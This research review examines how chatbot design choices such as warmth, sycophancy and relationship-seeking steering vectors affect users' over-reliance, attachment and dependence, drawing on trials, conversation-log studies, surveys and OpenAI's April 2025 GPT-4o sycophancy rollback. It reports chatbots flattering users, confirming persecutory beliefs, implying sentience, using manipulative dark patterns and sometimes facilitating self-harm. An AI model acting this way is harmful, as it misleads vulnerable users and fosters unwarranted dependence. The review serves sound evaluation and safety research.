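The next table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of two behaviours. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, which would raise a probability of 33% to 50%. For the two user ratings, the values compare a participant whose rating was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average with an average participant.

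| Factor | Odds of agreeing with a wrong answer | Odds of visiting a non-AI website |
|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | × 2.1 | × 0.6 (not significant) |
| More trust in chatbots | × 2.0 | × 0.07 |
| Question seems harder for a chatbot | × 0.15 | × 1.5 |

For an otherwise average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the researchers' model implies a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance with the warm one. That is a large effect for a few emojis and friendly phrases, but the estimate is uncertain. The warm style could plausibly multiply the odds of agreeing by anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.9.

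Switching to the warm chatbot had about the same effect as a one-standard-deviation difference in trust. This comparison is fairer than the one using single scale points, but it still depends on how much trust varied among the participants. They also rated their trust after the task, when the warm chatbot could already have influenced it.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong and other sources contradict it. Warmth had a statistically significant effect on agreement for wrong answers but not for right ones. But the two estimates were nearly identical (0.72 and 0.66 on the scale of their model), and their p-values fell just on either side of the usual threshold for significance. A simpler explanation is that warmth makes people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right, which would help them when the answer is correct and harm them when it isn't.

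Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a non-AI website for all six questions and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots were far less likely to look elsewhere. When they wanted more information, they tended to ask the same chatbot.

The researchers' model also estimates how much people differed after accounting for trust and the other measured factors. For this kind of model, statisticians often convert the estimate into a share:

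> Share of remaining variation between people = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between questions + π²/3)

The last term, about 3.3, stands for chance variation from one answer to the next. For visiting a non-AI website, the variance was 28.5 between people and zero between questions, so differences between people made up 28.5 / 31.8, or about 90%, of the total. For agreeing with wrong answers, the variances were 2.02 and 0.40, so the share was 2.02 / 5.71, or about 35%. Checking was therefore close to a fixed habit, while agreement depended more on the question and on chance.

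The 90% share describes differences in how much people checked, not the overall level of checking, so it does not show that users are responsible for 90% of the failure to check. Every page showed the chatbot's answer before the participant had done anything, which could have discouraged everyone from looking further. Because all participants experienced this feature, it would not show up in the differences between them, however strong its effect.

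The experiment may also have understated the importance of warmth, because its "neutral" chatbot was already fairly warm. Participants rated it 4.78 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, and rated the warm chatbot 5.66. A comparison with an impersonal chatbot might have produced a larger gap. It is also possible that most of the effect appears only at high levels of warmth, and the study's results do not show which is true.

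When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot's answers, only seven people mentioned its warmth, and four of them disliked it. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to detect the effect of warmth, as they were with sycophancy.

The result seems to conflict with the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where a friendly tone had no significant effect on people's judgements of their own conduct. But the tasks were very different, and tone may matter more when people have little else to base an answer on. Few people know which animal first recognised itself in a mirror, while most have some opinion about who was to blame in a quarrel.

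### Accuracy and approval

If people dislike being corrected, a company that removes sycophancy may lose users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined this by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, two others were mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no added instructions. All four scored about the same on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

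The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one of the four versions about policies such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Adding sycophancy to the ordinary version did not significantly improve any of these ratings, possibly because that version was already quite sycophantic. The objective version's lower ratings seem to justify Meng's concern about the drawbacks of reducing sycophancy, but the instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed. A more tactful objective version might have been rated higher.

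Participants changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, and the rate was about the same for all four versions. Counting changed opinions could miss the main effect of sycophancy, which is to reinforce opinions people already have. Opinions became stronger in 28% of discussions with the ordinary version and 19% with the objective one, but Naveed and Fain do not report a test of the difference. In a separate study with 198 people who received feedback on a draft email, the quality of the final email did not differ detectably between versions.

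### When persuasion becomes over-reliance

A chatbot can change someone's mind with a good argument without causing over-reliance. For example, it might persuade a man with flu not to take antibiotics by explaining that they do not work on viruses. He would be over-relying on the chatbot if he took them because it falsely told him that doctors now recommend antibiotics for flu.

Many cases fall in between, such as selective framing, where every statement may be true. A chatbot may also lead someone to the right conclusion for a poor reason, for example by insisting that it cares about them and would never mislead them. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the same appeal would work just as well for bad advice.

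An evaluator could test for this by having the chatbot argue for the opposite conclusion in the same style. If it persuades people equally well of true and false claims, they are probably responding to something other than the quality of the evidence. The evaluator could also tell participants afterwards which claims were false and see whether they return to their earlier views.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. This shows that people are willing to act on a chatbot's advice, but whether they relied on it too much depends on how good the advice was and what they would have done without it.

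AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A design effect on opinions can therefore be beneficial, and an evaluator who counted every change of mind as harm would penalise a chatbot for correcting users' mistakes.

Political opinions are harder to assess because there is often no correct answer, but researchers can still check the factual claims a chatbot makes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) checked such claims in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. It compared the effects of a model's size, its post-training (further training after it has learned to predict text), its instructions and its use of personal information about the user.

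Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and instructions by as much as 27%, while model size and personalization mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Developers control all four factors, so the differences in persuasiveness come from design. The loss of accuracy connects these results to over-reliance, because people moved further towards a position while receiving less accurate information about it.

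Personalization may still matter in other settings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite several studies in which AI dialogue was more persuasive when the system had information about the person.

### Attempted and successful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics ("propensity") and whether it changes what people believe or do ("efficacy"). In its studies of public policy, finance and health, a model's propensity did not consistently predict its efficacy.

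Benchmarks without human participants measure only propensity, so a model that constantly resorts to clumsy emotional appeals could score badly and influence nobody.

A tactic's success can also change while the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. Poonsiriwong and colleagues planned the same kinds of dark patterns for every participant's conversations, then tested several ways of alerting people to them. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Showing a warning when a dark pattern occurred reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings.

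The 18-point reduction is a design effect, although it comes from a tool that monitors the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. Compliance was therefore partly avoidable without choosing different users or teaching them anything in advance. Briefing people about dark patterns before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance.

People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow the manipulative recommendations, but the correlation was 0.22, so trust accounted for only about 5% of the variance in compliance. It is also unclear which came first, trust in AI in general or a good impression of this chatbot.

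Noticing manipulation and resisting it were separate problems. In all groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages, and the most effective warnings did not lead them to flag more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment on sponsored recommendations in which fewer than one in four shoppers noticed that the assistant was steering them. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence. In another experiment, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

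## Trials lasting weeks on attachment and dependence

Dependence develops slowly, so researchers can find out whether a design causes it only by assigning people to use that design for weeks and tracking their attachment.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that builds a social bond with the user. Their relationship-seeking chatbots joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences, talked about themselves and acted as if personally invested in the user.

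### A graded dose of relationship-seeking

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 16,000 examples that contrasted relationship-seeking replies with relationship-avoiding ones, then added it to one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta:

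> Steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At a dose of λ = 0, the model behaves normally. The trial varied λ from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it very warm and social, with intermediate versions at −0.5 and +0.5.

Written instructions give less control than steering. Each one-unit increase in λ raised the steered model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.78 points for GPT-4o with equivalent written instructions. Users can also override written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as that of a close friend, the instructed models' scores shifted by about four points and the steered model's by less than 0.25.

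The vector left most of the model's other abilities nearly unchanged at the doses in the trial, but it affected sycophancy, which rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest in tests over a slightly wider range of doses. The chatbots in the trial therefore differed in how much they agreed with users as well as in how friendly they were.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 completed at least one session and 1,820 stayed until the last day. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and were due to complete a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one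 session or four weeks, so comparisons between these groups are weaker.

### Attachment without a matching benefit

Every Friday, participants rated several statements from 0 to 100. One of them, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", measured separation distress. Compared with the two relationship-avoiding doses, the two relationship-seeking doses raised separation distress by 6.0 points, the sense that the AI understood the user by 10.3, and reliance by 2.7.

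Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences are effects of the chatbots' design. But the comparison chatbots were deliberately made cold, and the gap might be smaller against a plainer version of an ordinary product. The same limitation applies to the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which used a critical chatbot for comparison.

The reliance questions covered whether participants wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. They did not assess the quality of the advice, so some of the reliance measured by the 2.7 points may have been warranted. However, participants did not find the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful, which suggests that usefulness does not explain the greater reliance on them.

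Average scores for distress, understanding and reliance were between 42 and 50 in every version, which suggests that much of the attachment did not depend on the dose. Some of it could still come from the product, since every version offered daily attention and fluent conversation.

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. People usually want what they like, but in dependence they may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. Participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, separation distress rose in every group, and slightly faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly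 be an ordinary reaction to an ending.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in individuals. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their separation distress rose while their enjoyment fell. To compare groups, they used the "number needed to harm", the number of people who have to be exposed for one more to be affected:

> Number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

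There was about one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking design would then account for about a sixth of the cases in its group.

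Emotional topics also had a number of 23. The number was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. This corresponds to a difference of 9.1 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.7 from adding the two separate effects. These results show little sign of an interaction between chatbot design and topic, although the estimates are too rough to rule one out.

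"Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. They classified people by the direction of the two trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly would count as dependent.

The study also included a measure that didn't rely on ratings. At the end, participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% of participants did it. The rate was highest at a moderate dose, but the relationship-seeking group as a whole did not differ significantly from the relationship-avoiding group, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

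Relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. By the end, they had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and no significant effect on social health. On average, the design therefore produced a modest degree of emotional dependence, which the working definition describes as attachment without matching benefit.

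### Whether the topic is the user's contribution

For some outcomes, the topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. The table shows both effects in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Interest in AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
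| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

Emotional topics raised reliance about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. If the topic counts as something the user brings, this looks like evidence that reliance comes mainly from users.

The researchers chose the type of topic at random, so users' personalities and habits don't explain the 8.6 points. Outside a trial, people decide for themselves whether to confide in a chatbot, but products encourage them to. Replika invites users to talk about their feelings by promising a companion that truly cares, and a chatbot that opens by asking how the user's day went does the same.

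An evaluator could measure the effect of such an invitation by showing it to a random half of users. Suppose it raises the share of users who mainly discuss personal matters from 20% to 40%. If personal topics increase reliance by 8.6 points, as in the trial, the invitation would add 0.2 × 8.6, or about 1.7 points, to average reliance. That increase is an effect of the design, even though each user chose to accept the invitation. The invitation did not cause the other 20% to discuss personal matters, but the company still controls how the chatbot responds to them.

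The 8.6 points may also be inflated, because the statements about problems and advice suited one group better than the other. Someone discussing a career problem is more likely to receive advice they can act on than someone arguing about UK policy. A comparison with practical topics such as cooking or home repairs would be fairer, because people in both groups could act on the advice.

The ranking differs for other outcomes. Relationship-seeking had more than twice the effect of the topic on whether people saw the AI as a friend.

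### A dose curve that peaks in the middle

Attachment, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims too many feelings may put people off.

This complicates any test that assumes more of a feature is worse. An evaluator who compared only the two warmest versions would find that extra relationship-seeking reduced attachment, and might conclude it was harmless. A company with a very effusive chatbot could tone it down and make its users more attached. Evaluators therefore need to test several doses, including some well below the current product's.

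The shape of the curve also depends on the outcome measured. Participants' belief that AI is actually conscious rose steadily with the dose, and so did the model's sycophancy. The warmest version might therefore be the worst for factual over-reliance, even though it isn't the worst for attachment.

Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where ordinary chatbots fall on this curve. They sent each model the same 100 messages and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.27, roughly halfway between unsteered Llama and the peak for attachment. If the trend has continued, newer models may be closer to the peak.

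The researchers suggest that training on people's ratings could explain the trend, because the ratings usually come from short conversations, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

### Voice, text and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

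The first version of the paper reported that people in the voice groups ended the month slightly less dependent than those using text, scoring 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging voice. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

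The earlier result depended on adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, which can mislead because the design influenced that time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice keeps people talking and longer use makes them dependent, holding time constant removes part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

Differences between people were much larger than differences between designs. In the first version's analysis, someone whose initial dependence score was one point higher than another person's ended the trial about 0.76 points higher. This gap may not come entirely from the user, because Fang and colleagues took the "initial" measurement after participants had already used the chatbot for a week, so the score could include an early effect of the design. Previous use of companion chatbots and trust in the chatbot also predicted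 dependence, though participants rated their trust only at the end.

Average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28, and the heaviest users tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so heavy use could have been a cause or a result of loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't establish whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

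In an exploratory analysis, participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.16 points more dependent. If this result held up, it would be an interaction between the company's design and the user's gender. However, the researchers examined many relationships, and some would appear by chance.

Fang's team found no significant design effect, but this does not contradict Kirk and colleagues. Fang's team had fewer people in each group and mainly varied the voice and topic, while Kirk's team varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Most of Fang's participants also scored near the bottom of the dependence scale, with an average of 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, which makes small differences hard to detect.

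### Trials published in 2026

A three-week trial of sycophancy used a more realistic comparison than a cold or critical chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers used a second step to remove approving language from the neutral one. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions.

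Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their satisfaction with their real social lives, from 5.70 to 5.51, but did not change how much time they spent with others. These effects are small, about 0.2 standard deviations each, and may be smaller in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose situations in which approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

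The shift towards AI advice did not depend detectably on how much people trusted such advice beforehand, how agreeable they were or how strong their social networks were. If deference to machines were the main cause, the shift should have been larger among people who trusted AI advice more. The trial could still have missed a modest difference of this kind.

Memory has affected attachment less than relationship-seeking has. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory mostly made no difference, although participants clearly noticed it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot with memory, one with a profile based on a survey, or one with neither. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on personalization. Without the group whose chatbot had neither, an evaluator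 could have credited memory with a change that came from talking every day.

The largest trial varied people's use of AI rather than its design. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 and that participants nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

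This is good evidence that encouraging personal conversations can do harm, which is a reason to examine products that encourage them. It can't show which designs are responsible, because participants chose their own tools and, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the researchers never saw their conversations.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller, two-week trial of 296 first-term students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who used a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Chatbot users were also less likely than students paired with a person to keep up the routine afterwards.

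The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Continued use is therefore weak evidence of engineered dependence unless the evaluator knows how often people return to a comparable product.

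### What scheduled sessions leave out

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour and asked them to talk to the chatbot every weekday. This kept exposure similar across the groups, but it removed one of the main ways a design could cause dependence, which is to bring people back more often than they intended. The trial may therefore understate the effect of relationship-seeking in a real product. The schedule may also have created attachment among people who would not otherwise have talked to a chatbot every day, so the overall levels of attachment in the trial do not show how common it is among the public.

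The evidence on dependence also relies heavily on self-reports, and separation distress was measured with a single statement. Participants might agree that they were sad to finish just to be polite. Random assignment helps because politeness should be similar in every group, unless people feel they should be more polite to a friendly chatbot.

Llama 3.1 70B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, and the trial's chatbot had no voice or notifications. Commercial products could have larger effects because they are more capable, or smaller ones because their developers have added safeguards. The dose that produces the most attachment may also differ between models.

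A sample of the general population contains few people at high risk, so the averages could hide serious effects on them. Researchers could recruit more people who are lonely or already use companion apps, but would have to stop the trial if participants began to suffer serious harm.

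## Records of real use, user surveys and product changes

Records of real use include people whom trials tend to miss, such as those who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours a day. But these people also chose the product and how to use it, so researchers can easily mistake a difference between users for an effect of design, or the reverse.

### What researchers count in conversation logs

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI classifiers to search their companies' logs, so that nobody had to read the conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for emotional cues. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make judgements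 or take actions that did not reflect their own values.

Researchers outside the companies depend on users to share their conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Nguyen and colleagues used the donated Character.AI and Replika conversations described earlier.

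| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, including those of about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode | Emotional cues from the user or the chatbot, such as seeking support or using pet names | Most heavy users rarely showed any given cue |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 | Disempowerment potential, on a scale from none to severe | Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations |
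| Moore and colleagues | 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users | 28 behaviours by users and chatbots | Chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 12,726 user messages in 114 conversations | 14 user behaviours linked to emotional over-reliance | At least one behaviour in 9.8% of user messages |

A few people account for much of the worrying behaviour. Some heavy users in the OpenAI study showed emotional cues in more than half of their conversations. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the messages in which Nguyen and colleagues found signs of emotional over-reliance. This concentration may reflect the users' own traits, but a design that strongly affects a few susceptible people would produce the same pattern.

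Overall rates also depend on what people use a chatbot for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A chatbot popular with programmers could therefore have a low overall rate even if it handled personal questions badly. A low rate can also amount to many cases, since 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be about 76,000.

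### Who starts the pattern

In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, users typically began by looking for confirmation of something they already believed. Claude supplied it, and the users built on the answer. Claude rarely invented false information. In one group of conversations, people described being watched or persecuted and asked whether they were crazy, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof that they were right.

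Starting a pattern is different from causing its outcome. The man with flu also came to the chatbot with a mistaken belief, but the matter might have ended if the chatbot had corrected him.

Moore and colleagues looked at the order of messages more closely. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This suggests that the chatbots mirrored their users and then went further. However, romantic messages tend to cluster in the same conversations no matter who expresses interest first, so an evaluator would also want to know how often users expressed interest after the chatbot did.

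Messages expressing romantic interest also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance may keep people talking, or that people who talk for a long time may become romantic.

The chatbots' replies to users in crisis give clearer evidence about design. The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the user raised the subject every time. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They were evidently able to reply safely, since they often did, although the messages and their contexts differed.

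These 19 logs can't show what caused the users' delusions, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. They found sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, but it might be nearly as common in harmless conversations. One of their six signs of sycophancy was summarising what the user had said, which a good listener also does.

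Nguyen and colleagues counted only users' behaviour, so their totals do not show what prompted it. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a companion with its own experiences, as when one user asked to hear about its life as a spy. Chatbots on that app play characters, so the user may have been going along with the role. Another user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and Replika asked for the user's name. The user angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. That user was demanding human-like behaviour, but Replika is marketed as a companion.

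Only an experiment can show how much of the users' behaviour is a response to the chatbot. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on data from the 981-person ChatGPT trial described in the previous section. The engaging voice showed more emotional cues than the neutral voice, but its users did not consistently show more than users of the neutral voice.

### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

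Conversation logs rarely show whether someone accepted a wrong answer, because researchers often do not know which answers were wrong or what the user did next. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance that do not depend on the answer. They grouped similar sequences of clicks, scrolling and typing from their experiment with planted misinformation, then checked which sequences were associated with over-reliance.

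People who relied less on the misinformation worked more independently after checking a reply and often edited text they had pasted. Those who relied on it more skipped the instructions, pasted whole sections, kept returning to the chatbot's replies and moved around the page in large jumps. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, which might look like careful checking in an ordinary log, but they still accepted the misinformation.

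An evaluator could compare how often these signs occur with two versions of a chatbot. The evaluator would first need to test the signs on each version, because some design changes could affect a sign without affecting over-reliance. For example, a new "copy" button might lead people to paste more text without making them less careful about its content.

### What users report

Surveys can reach people whose conversations researchers never see. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They classified as dependent the 74 who agreed that they felt dependent on AI. They also asked how 15 aspects of chatbot design affected participants' use.

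Only one of the 15 aspects, the chatbot's validation or support of the user's thoughts and feelings, clearly separated the two groups. The typical dependent participant said this somewhat increased their use, while the typical non-dependent participant reported no effect. This fits the experiments on sycophancy. The other 14 aspects may still have influenced use, because the researchers counted only large differences between the groups, and a feature that increased everyone's use equally would not stand out.

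The survey also gives reason to doubt how researchers measure dependence. On average, participants who considered themselves dependent disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales, many of which concern emotional need. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. Most described using them constantly, saving time, and handing over learning or decisions. They used chatbots more often than the other participants, but their sessions did not clearly differ in length.

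Some of the causes they described lay outside both the user and the chatbot. One programmer had moved from writing code to reviewing what the AI wrote, and mentioned growing pressure to work faster. A plainer chatbot would not remove that pressure, and an evaluator who considers only design and automation bias could wrongly attribute its effects to one of them.

Forum posts give more detail but come from an even narrower group. Researchers at UBC analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. They identified three patterns: role play and fantasy, emotional attachment, and endless searching for information. Loneliness and the chatbots' agreeableness both contributed. Among people who had become emotionally attached, building relationships offline helped most.

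The same researchers found that Character.AI showed people trying to delete their accounts a message warning that they would lose "the love we shared". The message is direct evidence of a design choice, but not of its effect on users.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and over 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum. About 1.4% of the discussion linked sycophancy to addiction, but this figure does not show how common addiction is among users, because the researchers searched for terms related to sycophancy and many users never post. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation said they deliberately sought affirming replies, though ChatGPT's developer still decided how flattering those replies would be.

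### When users choose the product

Comparing the users of two products can be seriously misleading. In the invented scenarios below, 30% of lonely users and 10% of other users become dependent on a plain app.

| Scenario | Dependent users of warm app | Dependent users of plain app | Apparent effect of warmth | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth has no effect. Lonely people make up 80% of the warm app's users and 20% of the plain app's. | 26% | 14% | +12 points | 0 |
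| Warmth adds 10 points for everyone. Lonely people make up 20% of the warm app's users and 70% of the plain app's. | 24% | 24% | 0 | +10 points |

In the first scenario, the warm app looks harmful only because it attracts lonely people. In the second, a harmful design looks safe because the people most likely to become dependent use the other app.

Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT's voice feature. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, Phang and colleagues found most emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The voice feature may not have caused this difference, because when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot showed emotional cues more often in text. A likely explanation is that people outside the trial prefer voice for personal conversations, although the trial also differed from ordinary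 use because many participants were given set topics.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing lonely users only with other lonely users. This works only for traits they have measured. If the chatbot itself makes people lonelier, this comparison can also hide part of the harm, just as adjusting for time spent could in the voice trial.

Surveying the same people twice helps establish whether chatbot use or lower well-being came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 chatbot users and found that greater engagement was associated with less time with other people, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. By the second survey, 108 of them had stopped using the chatbot. This could make the chatbot look safer than it is if the people it harmed were more likely to quit, but the results were similar with and without those 108 people. Another event, such as a divorce,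 could still explain the association by leading someone to use a chatbot more, see fewer people and feel worse.

Researchers can avoid this kind of self-selection by randomly assigning some people to stop using AI, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Two weeks after the experiment ended, people in that group still reported using AI less than the control group. However, ChatGPT records from the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference. Some participants may have misjudged their use or cut back on other AI products. The experiment also tested the effect of using AI at all, not the effect of any particular design.

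### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A product change can avoid self-selection because it reaches people who did not ask for it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

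The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday, the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

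Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Evaluators who test features one at a time may miss problems, because design choices can interact with each other as well as with users' traits.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

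An A/B test is close to the comparison an evaluator needs, but these tests measured approval and patterns of use, not whether people accepted more wrong answers. Approval can be a misleading substitute. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs as a result. Ratings fell below average only where users showed signs of regretting judgements or actions, so thumbs-up data may miss people who never realise they were misled.

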